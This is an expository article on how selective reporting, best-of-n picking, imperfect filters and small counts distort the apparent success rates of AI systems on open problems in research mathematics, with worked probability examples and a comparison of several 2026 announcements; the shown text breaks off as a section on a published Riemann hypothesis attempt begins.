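# Selection effects and missing denominators in reported AI successes on research mathematics

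## Why a reported success does not give a success rate

AI systems now solve open problems in research mathematics, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. Companies, university groups and hobbyists announce the solutions, and mathematicians or computer programs then check the proofs. Most announcements omit the problems that the same system failed to solve, and often the number of tries, the money spent and the help that people gave. Such a report can show that AI is able to solve a hard problem, but not how often it does so, because calculating a success rate requires counting the failures too.

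OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, posted on 1 August 2026, presents new results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and did not say how many problems it had tried. Its system's success rate would be one in two if it tried twenty problems, but one in two hundred if it tried two thousand. The ten proofs would be the same in either case, so a mathematician deciding whether to give the system a problem of her own cannot work out the success rate from them.

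OpenAI tried its model Astra on more major open problems than the ten it solved. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that the company had tried others without success but did not say how many. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out the missing number the day the results came out.

The reported price is also hard to interpret without the number of problems attempted. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens (the units of text by which companies bill for the use of a model) needed to find the ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem. If this sum covers only the solved problems, and a failure costs about as much as a success, then finding ten solutions in a trial of twenty problems cost $4,000, or $400 per solution, and finding ten in a trial of two thousand cost $400,000,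 or $40,000 per solution.

A longer list of successes does not give a success rate either. By 21 September, OpenAI was reporting in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. That is a remarkable number, but it is consistent with the model having tried 200 problems or 20,000.

### Two rates from one record

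The missing *denominator* is the full set of problems or attempts, including failures, from which the reported successes come. Counting problems gives a different rate from counting attempts. An *attempt* is one run of an AI system on one problem, until it produces a final output or stops. The *single-attempt rate* is the share of attempts that give a correct solution. The *problem-level rate* is the share of problems that the system solves at least once, however many attempts it takes.

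If a team makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems and gets 12 correct solutions, spread over four problems, its single-attempt success rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, and its problem-level rate is 4%. Both rates are correct, but someone who can make only one attempt cares about the 1.2%, while a laboratory with a large budget and a long list of problems may reasonably care more about the 4%.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, records three attempts by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns the trees that a graph with enough edges must contain. One attempt produced a proof. The headline "AI proves Erdős–Sós conjecture" would be true, but readers could not learn from it that there were two other attempts.

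### From a list of problems to a referee

A result passes through several selections on its way to the mathematician who judges it, starting well before anyone writes an announcement, and each one removes failures from view. The unit distance conjecture is a good example because the people involved described their parts in unusual detail. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this.

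Someone first has to choose the problems. OpenAI wrote that it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not give the collection's size. Testing a model on a collection of problems is common. Daniel Litt, one of nine mathematicians who examined the disproof for *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), observed there that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some portion of them. Calculating that portion, which is the problem-level success rate, requires the length of the list.

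The choice of list also affects how significant a success is. Some Erdős problems are central to their fields, but others, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, were forgotten until a website collected them, and were then solved by routine changes to well-known techniques. A few problems listed as open may already have been solved in print. Finding such a published solution with an AI system is called *literature retrieval*. It is useful, and according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it once seemed to be the source of most of AI's extra power in mathematics. But it is different from producing a new solution, and counting the two together inflates the success rate for new solutions.

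"Solved in one attempt" can describe very different amounts of work. The system is sometimes a model with a prompt, but often it is a model inside a *harness*, software that calls the model many times, checks its work and assembles an answer. A full run of a harness on a problem still counts as one attempt, although it may contain hundreds of calls to the model and cost far more than a single reply.

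Many attempts yield many wrong proofs, so a team needs a way to filter them out. It can have another model grade the output, or it can require a *formal proof*, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. A proof that passes this check is correct, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem. But passing the check does not show how often attempts succeed, because Lean accepts a valid proof whether it came on the first try or the thousandth.

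After the automatic filter, a person usually looks through what is left and picks something to show. Presenting only the best of *n* attempts at a problem is called *best-of-n*. People may also tidy the chosen text. Alon and colleagues explain that in the unit distance case, the internal model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then refined the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. "One shot" describes the attempt that worked. Readers can't infer reliability from it, because it doesn't include how many other one-shot attempts, at this problem or others on the list, failed.

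Two OpenAI employees then asked Litt, an outside mathematician, to check the argument because he knew the number theory it used, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Unlike most referees, the reviewers had a record of the model's reasoning as well as the finished proof. Arul Shankar noticed in this record that the model spent most of its effort building a counterexample, although the prevailing belief was that the conjecture was true. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

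Review can provide strong evidence about one proof and the successful run that produced it, but not about how often the model produces such proofs. Reviewers don't see the failed attempts, so they would receive the same file whether the model succeeded half the time or once in two hundred tries. Referees of human work don't see failures either, but nobody minds because people don't read a journal article as a measurement of its author's success rate, whereas they do read AI results as a measurement of the model's.

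Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, wrote that the result does not show all the times AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Many mathematicians know of these failures from experience, but other readers do not and can easily draw the wrong conclusion. She added that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

After verifying the first proof, OpenAI measured a success rate for the unit distance problem by running its models on it with varying amounts of computation. This rate measures how reliably the models could repeat a success on a problem that one of them had already solved, and it may be far from their success rate on the rest of the collection.

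A test from three months earlier illustrates some of what selection can hide. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten research questions that AI teams had a week to answer. OpenAI (2026) submitted ten proof attempts and, after hearing from experts, believed that at least five had a high chance of being correct. Because outsiders had set the questions, the doubtful answers remained visible alongside the good ones. If OpenAI had picked the questions itself and released only the five strongest proofs, a referee would have seen only good proofs.

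### What the reports leave out

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), based on Fields medallist Terence Tao's lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, gives the best-known diagnosis of the problem. It starts from the deliberately vague claim that some AI tools can, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some rate of success. Depending on what each "some" stands for, the claim could be trivial or could overturn the mathematics profession.

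In Tao's view, most of the public evidence does not come from controlled conditions and so cannot establish a success rate. Reporting bias is severe, because "successes are announced and failures are not". The announcements also often omit the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding, the computation used, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

Human scaffolding, also called *human steering* here, covers anything people do that affects the outcome, including choosing the problem, hinting at an approach, picking among outputs and repairing the text. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the users behind the famous results are likely to be mathematically sophisticated and have not published their prompts, so human insight may have guided the search to an unknown degree.

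Overlap with earlier literature is a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from its training data; towards the other, it recombines known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. The unit distance disproof is near the research end, but Wood found that it drew on closely related published ideas without citing them properly. Judging where a result falls on this range requires expertise, and experts will sometimes disagree.

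Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth gap to Tao's list, the lack of systematic comparisons between models on the same problems. After OpenAI announced its ten results, the mathematician Levent Alpöge tried the same problems with Claude Fable, a rival model from Anthropic that he had earlier used to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. According to the account thezvi quotes, he had solutions to five within a day, using a generic prompt and no internet access. So OpenAI's results partly reflected its new model and partly the fact that someone had finally tried a strong model on these problems.

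Even that comparison favours OpenAI's model, which scored ten out of ten because OpenAI drew up the list from its successes. Fable might have solved problems on which OpenAI's model failed, but nobody outside the company could know, because OpenAI did not publish those problems. A fair comparison needs a list fixed before either model starts, which Adamczewski and Bloom set out to provide. Outsiders often cannot run such a comparison on the newest systems, because some laboratories test advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, asked the laboratories to stop doing this.

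### Why failures go unreported

Successes can be overrepresented in public reports without anyone being dishonest. Tao (2026) explained in a January social media post that a person or company whose AI tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to report the failure, and that a report of failure is less likely to spread online than a report of success.

Tao argues that the AI industry's financial incentives reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote, and "we solved ten famous problems" is much easier to quote than a table of 2,000 runs. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should have run an older model on the ten problems as a control, but he understands that it did not because this would have meant more work for "worse marketing".

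Academic users have almost nowhere to publish a failed attempt with a chatbot, because journals print theorems. Such a failure does not even show that the problem is beyond the model, since a better prompt or a bigger budget might have worked. Tao thinks mathematics now needs new venues for negative and partial results.

Some failed attempts become public only by chance. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent years on quantum parallel repetition, one of the ten problems in OpenAI's announcement. When the solution appeared, he wrote down his reactions and mentioned in passing that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem a month earlier and it had not made much progress. He would have had no occasion to mention this if OpenAI had not succeeded. Presumably a great many mathematicians have made similar attempts on problems that are still open and have not told anyone.

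A complete worldwide denominator is out of reach. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that anyone can try an Erdős problem, so nobody can count all the people who tried or the models and computation they used. A company can count its own experiments, but Epoch AI complains that the companies with the most impressive results have disclosed little about how they got them.

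Some teams do publish the whole record. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao and three colleagues tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven also began to log both the successes and the failures of leading models on open problems. In January 2026, Tao used their log to put the success rate on Erdős problems at about one or two per cent. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is out of date. But more than 600 problems were open at the time, so even that rate would give about six to twelve solutions, enough for a steady run of exciting announcements.

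Other sciences call this the file-drawer problem, a name the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave it in 1979. Studies that find an effect are published, while studies that find nothing stay in the researcher's file drawer, so the published record exaggerates the effect. The problem is less serious in mathematics in one respect. Unreported failures can make a false finding in psychology look true, but a correct proof stays correct however many failed attempts came before it. In mathematics, they distort only the reader's idea of how often attempts produce such proofs.

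## How selection changes the rate: the arithmetic

Elementary probability is enough to calculate how much each omission can change a success rate. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a named source reports them, and *p* is always the chance that a single attempt gives a correct solution.

### Repeated attempts

A system that makes *n* independent attempts at a problem fails only if every attempt fails. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

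1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2%, one attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one solution. A company that makes 100 attempts per problem could announce solutions to most problems of this kind. A mathematician who made one attempt at each of 50 such problems would solve one on average.

"Independent" means that the outcome of one attempt does not change the next one's chance of success. If researchers read the failed attempts and rewrite the prompt, later attempts have a different *p*, and some of the apparent benefit of repetition comes from human steering.

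The 87% also depends on every problem being equally hard. Suppose instead that the system always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt rate is still 2%, but its problem-level rate is also 2%, however many attempts it makes per problem. Tao's estimate for Erdős problems was close to this case. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he estimated that one to two per cent of the open problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time.

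A system can also average 2% in many ways between these extremes. The table gives the share of problems that each of four invented systems solves at least once.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every problem | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 4% on half the problems, 0 on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 20% on a tenth of the problems, 0 on the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
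| 100% on one problem in 50, 0 on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Repeated attempts help on problems where the system has a small but real chance of success. They add nothing where the chance is zero, and very little where the first attempt would probably have worked. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average rate into the formula always gives an upper limit on the share of problems that repeated attempts solve. For a fixed average, any spread of difficulty lowers that share, and a wider spread lowers it further. As the number of attempts grows, the share approaches the share of problems that the system has any chance of solving.

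Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at how a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, did on 128 competition problems from the MATH test. Its average success rate was 27% per attempt. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates on the individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

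The very hard problems also determine how quickly further attempts raise the share of problems solved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts by another family of small models at MATH problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. But the average over all the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems with tiny chances of success stayed unsolved even after many attempts. If every problem has *p* = 2%, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts the unsolved share from 13% to about two in a billion. Under a power law with an exponent of one half, the same increase in attempts would cut it from 13% to about 4%.

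### Estimating pass@k

Researchers usually report the effect of repetition as *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. The obvious way to measure it is to make *k* attempts at each problem and count the problems solved, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a steadier method. They make a larger number of attempts *n* at each problem, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

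1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one success.

Take again the team that made ten attempts at each of 100 problems and got 12 correct solutions, spread over four problems. Suppose those four had one, two, four and five correct attempts. Pass@1, the single-attempt rate, is then 1.2%, and pass@10, the problem-level rate, is 4%. For pass@5, the problem with one correct attempt counts as half solved, because half of the possible groups of five attempts include the correct one. The other three count as 78%, 98% and nearly 100% solved, so pass@5 is 3.25%. Someone who knew only the 1.2% and assumed the problems were equally hard would have predicted a pass@10 of 11%, almost three times the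 actual 4%.

Chen and colleagues also warn against putting the observed success rate on each problem into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For the problem with one success in ten, this gives a 41% chance of success in five attempts instead of 50%. The estimate is too low on average because the formula amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice.

The team has to fix *n* in advance. Suppose it instead stops at the first success on each problem and records the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts. A success on the first attempt is then recorded as 100%, and one on the hundredth as 1%. If *p* is 2% on every problem, the recorded rates average about 8%. Dividing all the successes by all the attempts removes nearly all of this error, but a reader can do that only if the team publishes the number of attempts.

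Whatever the estimator, results from a limited number of attempts give little information about what far more attempts would achieve. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved per attempt has more than a one-in-three chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts, yet 1,000 attempts would almost certainly solve it. After 100 failures, nobody can tell such a problem from an impossible one. For this reason, Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, finds that the data give only a lower bound on the share of problems a model could ever solve. The same is true of pass@*k* when *k* is much larger than *n*.

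### Picking the best attempt

Repeated attempts give a system more chances to be right, but someone still has to find a correct answer among them. Suppose a system makes ten independent attempts at a problem, each with a 5% chance of being correct. If a referee receives one of the ten at random, the proof is correct 5% of the time. If someone who can always recognize a correct proof chooses which one to send, the proof is correct about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The referee then sees a success rate eight times as high from the same system.

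Pass@*k* is therefore the success rate of a system together with a perfect picker. Chen and colleagues measured how much the picker contributes on 164 programming problems. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they picked using the tests that graded the answers. So most of the gain from 100 attempts required a way to recognise a correct answer.

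In mathematics, a Lean proof checker is a nearly perfect picker, but for proofs in ordinary English the picker is usually a mathematician or another AI model. A user without the mathematician's time or knowledge will not get the mathematician's 40% rate.

For questions with a short final answer, a common substitute is to take a vote among the attempts. Bay and Yearick point out that voting converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If 30% of attempts give the correct answer and 40% agree on one particular wrong answer, then making more attempts increases both the chance that the vote will be wrong and the chance that at least one attempt is correct. In the model outputs released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Iyengar found that at least one attempt was correct on 98% of the MATH problems, but a majority vote was correct on only about 43%.

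### Filters that make mistakes

An AI grader that filters a system's outputs will make some mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the outputs are correct, and that the filter passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are correct and 45 of these pass. The other 950 are wrong, and 95 of these pass. The referees receive 140 outputs, of which 45, or 32%, are correct. In general, if the filter passes a share *t* of correct outputs and a share *f* of wrong ones, the correct share of what gets through is

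*t*·*p* / (*t*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

Medicine uses the same formula to work out how many people with a positive test result have the disease. John Ioannidis made it famous outside medicine with *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), which argued that a statistically significant finding can easily be false if most of the hypotheses scientists test are false.

If a harder list of problems lowers the share of correct outputs to 0.5%, only 4% of the outputs that the same filter sends to referees will be correct. A referee might conclude that the filter had got worse, though only the problems had changed. The share of wrong proofs that get through has the largest effect on this result. If the filter passed 1% of wrong outputs instead of 10%, the correct share in the original example would rise from 32% to 83%.

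If a filter passes some wrong proofs, a system's accuracy has a ceiling, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and Iyengar gives an exact formula for the case in which the system submits one accepted output at random. In the example, each attempt has a 14% chance of passing the filter. With ten attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one passes is 78%, and the submitted output is then correct 32% of the time. The system therefore submits a correct proof for 25% of problems, compared with 40% if it always picked a correct proof when it had produced one. With a thousand attempts, it submits a correct proof for 32% of problems, which is the ceiling.

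Adding a second grader helps only if the two graders make different mistakes. Two independent graders, each as good as the first, would together pass 81% of the correct outputs and 1% of the wrong ones, raising the share of passed outputs that are correct from 32% to 81%. But if both graders accept the same wrong proofs, the second adds very little. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A report that "several models checked the proof" is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how often those models make the same mistakes.

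### Choosing what to report

After the referees have finished, people decide what to make public. Let *a* be the chance that someone reports a success, and *b* the chance that someone reports a failure. The share of successes among the reports is

*p*·*a* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*)

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts with a success rate of *p* = 2%, and report 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures. The 200 successes lead to 180 reports and the 9,800 failures lead to 98, so 65% of the 278 reports describe a success. Anyone who judged the system only by these reports would think it worked about two times in three.

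Among reported results, the odds of success are the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, so only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. Here, selective reporting turns odds of 1 to 49 into 90 to 49. If people reported both successes and failures a tenth as often, there would be about 28 reports instead of 278, but 65% would still be successes, so the number of reports doesn't show how selective the reporting is. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, likewise note that multiplying every result's chance of publication in a scientific journal by a constant doesn't change the bias.

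A reader who sees that 65% of reported attempts succeeded can conclude very little about the true success rate without knowing how much more readily people report successes than failures. The true rate is 65% if people report both equally readily, 16% if they report successes ten times as readily, and 0.2% if they report them 900 times as readily. If nobody reports failures, as with OpenAI's ten results, the reported success rate is 100% for any system that ever succeeds.

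Filtering and reporting follow the same formula, so their effects multiply. The filter in the earlier example multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 9, and reporting multiplies them again by 90. Together they could make a system whose outputs are correct once in 500 appear to be correct 62% of the time.

Andrews and Kasy found a way to estimate the ratio in other sciences, using projects that repeated sets of published experiments. Without selective publication, a repeat would be as likely to come out above the original result as below it, so an imbalance indicates selection. In experimental economics and psychology, they estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones.

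The method could in principle work for AI, as long as people report some failures. Suppose that the 278 reports concern different problems and that the system is the one in the table with a 20% chance on a tenth of the problems. Someone then reruns it once on each problem. All 180 reported successes come from the solvable tenth, so on average 36 succeed again and 144 fail. Of the 98 reported failures, an average of 1.6 succeed on the rerun. Dividing 144 by 1.6 gives 90, which is the ratio of *a* to *b*. In practice, so few of the reported failures would succeed that the estimate would be very noisy unless there were many more reports.

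Rerunning only the successes overstates the system's success rate. In this example, 20% of the reruns succeed, ten times the true rate of 2%, because a problem that the system has solved once is probably one of the easier ones for it. OpenAI's reruns of the unit distance problem have the same bias.

### Outputs without a verdict

Refereeing a research proof can take weeks, so some outputs may never get a verdict. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, and referees check 60 and find 12 correct. The success rate is 12% if the other 40 are all wrong and 52% if they are all correct. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting from such worst-case and best-case bounds when data are missing. The gap between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 40 percentage points, so it would be the same if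 referees had checked 6,000 of 10,000 outputs.

Dividing 12 by 60 gives 20%, which is a fair estimate if the unchecked outputs are like the checked ones. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. Manski thinks it is rarely believable outside an ideal randomised experiment, and it seems especially doubtful here, since a team short of referees will naturally send them the most promising proofs.

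Under the weaker assumption that the unchecked outputs are no more likely to be correct than the checked ones, the upper bound falls from 52% to 20%, so the true rate lies between 12% and 20%. Manski's general rule is that stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions.

Checking a few more randomly chosen outputs can be better than arguing about assumptions. Suppose referees check ten of the 40 unchecked outputs, chosen at random, and find all ten wrong. With 95% confidence, at most nine of the 40 are correct, so the upper bound falls from 52% to 21% without any assumption about how the team chose the original 60. If the team had picked the ten itself, the same verdicts would have lowered the upper bound only to 42%.

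### Small counts

Even if a team publishes every attempt and every verdict, the success rate can still be uncertain, because research problems are scarce and most trials are small. Suppose a system solves one problem out of 50. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives 2% plus or minus 3.9 percentage points, so the interval starts at minus 1.9%, which is impossible. The formula is worse at zero successes, where it gives a margin of error of zero. That would mean 50 failures prove the system can never succeed.

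Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations of AI models. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. One alternative is the *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the value of *p* that gives a 2.5% chance of at least as many successes as were observed, and its upper end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of at most that many. For one success in 50, the interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. For 20 successes in 1,000, also a 2% rate, it runs from 1.2% to 3.1%.

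The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that runs from 0.4% to 10.5% for one success in 50. The choice matters little here, because under either interval one success in 50 is consistent with rates that differ by a factor of more than 20. For the one proof in three attempts at the Erdős–Sós conjecture, the exact interval runs from 0.8% to 91%.

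If a system fails *n* times in a row, its success rate is probably below 3/*n*. This *rule of three* comes from finding the success rate *p* at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for *n* above 30. They wrote it for surgeons, who might call an operation safe because none of their own patients had been harmed yet. A mathematician who has watched a model fail on 50 problems should likewise allow for a success rate of up to 6%.

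These intervals treat each attempt as independent, which is inaccurate when a team makes many attempts at the same problems. The team with 12 successes in 1,000 attempts would get an interval from 0.6% to 2.1%. That interval is too narrow as a guide to new problems, because all 12 successes came from four problems, and a different hundred problems might have included two or eight that the system could solve.

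Bay and Yearick borrow a correction from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem, then *n* attempts at that problem are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

attempts at different problems. For the system in the table that can solve only a tenth of the problems, ρ is about 0.18. Ten attempts at one problem are then worth fewer than four attempts at different problems, and no number of attempts is worth more than about 5.4. A team that wants to know how well its system does on research mathematics in general should usually spend its money on more problems.

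However, if the only question is how the system does on one particular list, an interval that treats each attempt as a fresh draw is too wide, because a system that always solves the same problems will get the same score on that list every time. Ye cites work on code evaluation in which such an interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

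### More data or more disclosure

Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty that comes from small counts. Repeated attempts at each problem also help with the spread of difficulty, because they gradually separate the problems a system can solve from those it can't, except where its chance of success is very small.

More data of the same kind does not remove the effects of picking, filtering, selective reporting or missing verdicts. Manski calls these *identification problems*, which researchers can reduce "only by collecting better data". In the earlier example, 65% of the 278 reports are successes, with an interval from roughly 59% to 70%. Collecting 100 times as many reports in the same way would narrow the interval to between 64% and 65%, making readers more confident in a figure far above the true rate of 2%.

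Disclosure can take comparatively little effort because it doesn't require another run of the model. If a company says how many attempts it made at each problem and how many it judged correct, a reader can undo the effect of picking. To undo the effect of a filter, a reader needs the filter's error rates, which the company can estimate by having referees check random samples of the outputs the filter passed and those it rejected. A company that lists all the problems it tried removes the reporting problem for its own trial, though not for everyone else's.

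### When selection makes AI look worse

In the examples so far, selective reporting makes a system look better than it is, but the same formula shows that it can also make a system look worse. Suppose a system succeeds half the time and its users, who find its mistakes funny, are five times as likely to post a failure as a success. Only 17% of the posts will show a success. Filters can hide successes too. The filter that passed 90% of correct outputs rejected five of 50 correct proofs, and a model that finds a valid argument but fails to write it in Lean gets no credit on a test that requires a formal proof.

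The choice of problems can lower the rate much further. Suppose a laboratory takes the system with a 20% chance on a tenth of the problems, makes ten attempts at each problem on a long list, and removes every problem it solves. About nine in ten of the solvable problems are now gone. The system's single-attempt rate on the remaining problems is 0.24%, down from 2%, although the system has not changed. If every problem had been equally hard, removing the solved ones would not have changed the rate, so the drop comes entirely from the spread of difficulty.

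When an AI system solves a problem, people take it off lists of open problems, so the lists keep only the problems that AI hasn't solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark is even more selective, because Bloom chose its 68 problems in August 2026 from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open, looking for the most difficult and interesting. AI systems could score low on such problems and still have a much higher success rate on the ones that AI had already solved or that mathematicians had neglected.

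This also makes progress hard to see. Suppose a new model is twice as likely as the old one to solve each problem in the last example. On the problems the old model did not solve, it would score about 0.5%, and anyone who compared that with the old model's original 2% would conclude the new model was worse.

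## Announced solutions and the public lists that collect them

Correcting for selection requires numbers that only the people who ran the system have, such as how many problems they tried and how many attempts they made at each. The obvious place to look for these numbers is the announcement itself. Three of the main announcements of 2026 were the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, announced by OpenAI on 20 May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, posted by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on 20 July, and OpenAI's ten results, published on 1 August. Announcements of failed attempts are rarer, but Anthropic described one in August, in which its model Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and obtained a lesser result.

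| | Unit distance (May) | Jacobian conjecture (July) | Ten results (August) | Riemann attempt (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem list | "A collection of Erdős problems", size not stated | One problem, which a friend had asked about; others not stated | "A selection of ten", number tried not stated | One problem, named at the start |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Two sessions |
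| Compute | Not stated for the original run | Not stated | Tokens worth about $2,000 | 31 million output tokens |
| Prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Described, with transcripts |
| Verification | Nine outside mathematicians | Formal proofs the same day | A Lean proof of each result | Two Anthropic mathematicians, two outside experts and a Lean proof |

The three successes were well verified, but the announcements gave very little other information. This makes sense if an announcement is meant to convince mathematicians that a problem is solved. A wrong proof would embarrass the company, but leaving out the number of problems tried doesn't weaken the claim.

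### What the announcements disclosed

OpenAI said in May that its model was a general-purpose one, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, fitted with software for searching through proof strategies, or aimed at the unit distance problem in particular. This rules out the possibility that a team spent months preparing the system for that one conjecture, but the same model may have failed on many other problems.

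Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). A second success, by another company's model, makes it harder to dismiss the first as a fluke. But Anthropic would have been unlikely to announce a failed attempt.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near a given point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture went, then the map has an inverse that is also polynomial. Alpöge's post gave a map of three-dimensional space that takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

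(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere. But the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it can't have an inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) appeared on the day of the post and checks the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and above, although Liu notes that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which was still open in November.

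The post gives few details about how the result came about. In the text reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the conjecture and the model Claude Fable for "working during the world cup final". Readers learn who chose the problem and might guess that the successful run took an afternoon, but they can't tell how many questions Alpöge had already given Fable that week.

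Of the three successes, only OpenAI's ten results came with a reported cost, and sources disagree about what it covers. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* gives the $2,000 that OpenAI reported as the cost of all ten, which is the natural reading. Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 per problem, or up to $20,000 in total.

On either reading, the price is hypothetical. Astra was not yet out, so OpenAI used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold. The price also covers only the search for solutions. It excludes the tokens Astra later used to help people prepare the manuscripts and to write the Lean proofs. Writing the proofs may well have used more tokens than the search.

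OpenAI released the model's narration of its thinking for each of the ten solutions, as it had released an abridged chain of thought in May. These documents interest mathematicians who want to know where an idea came from, but they all describe runs that worked.

### A published failure

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that govern the distribution of the primes all lie on a single line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do.

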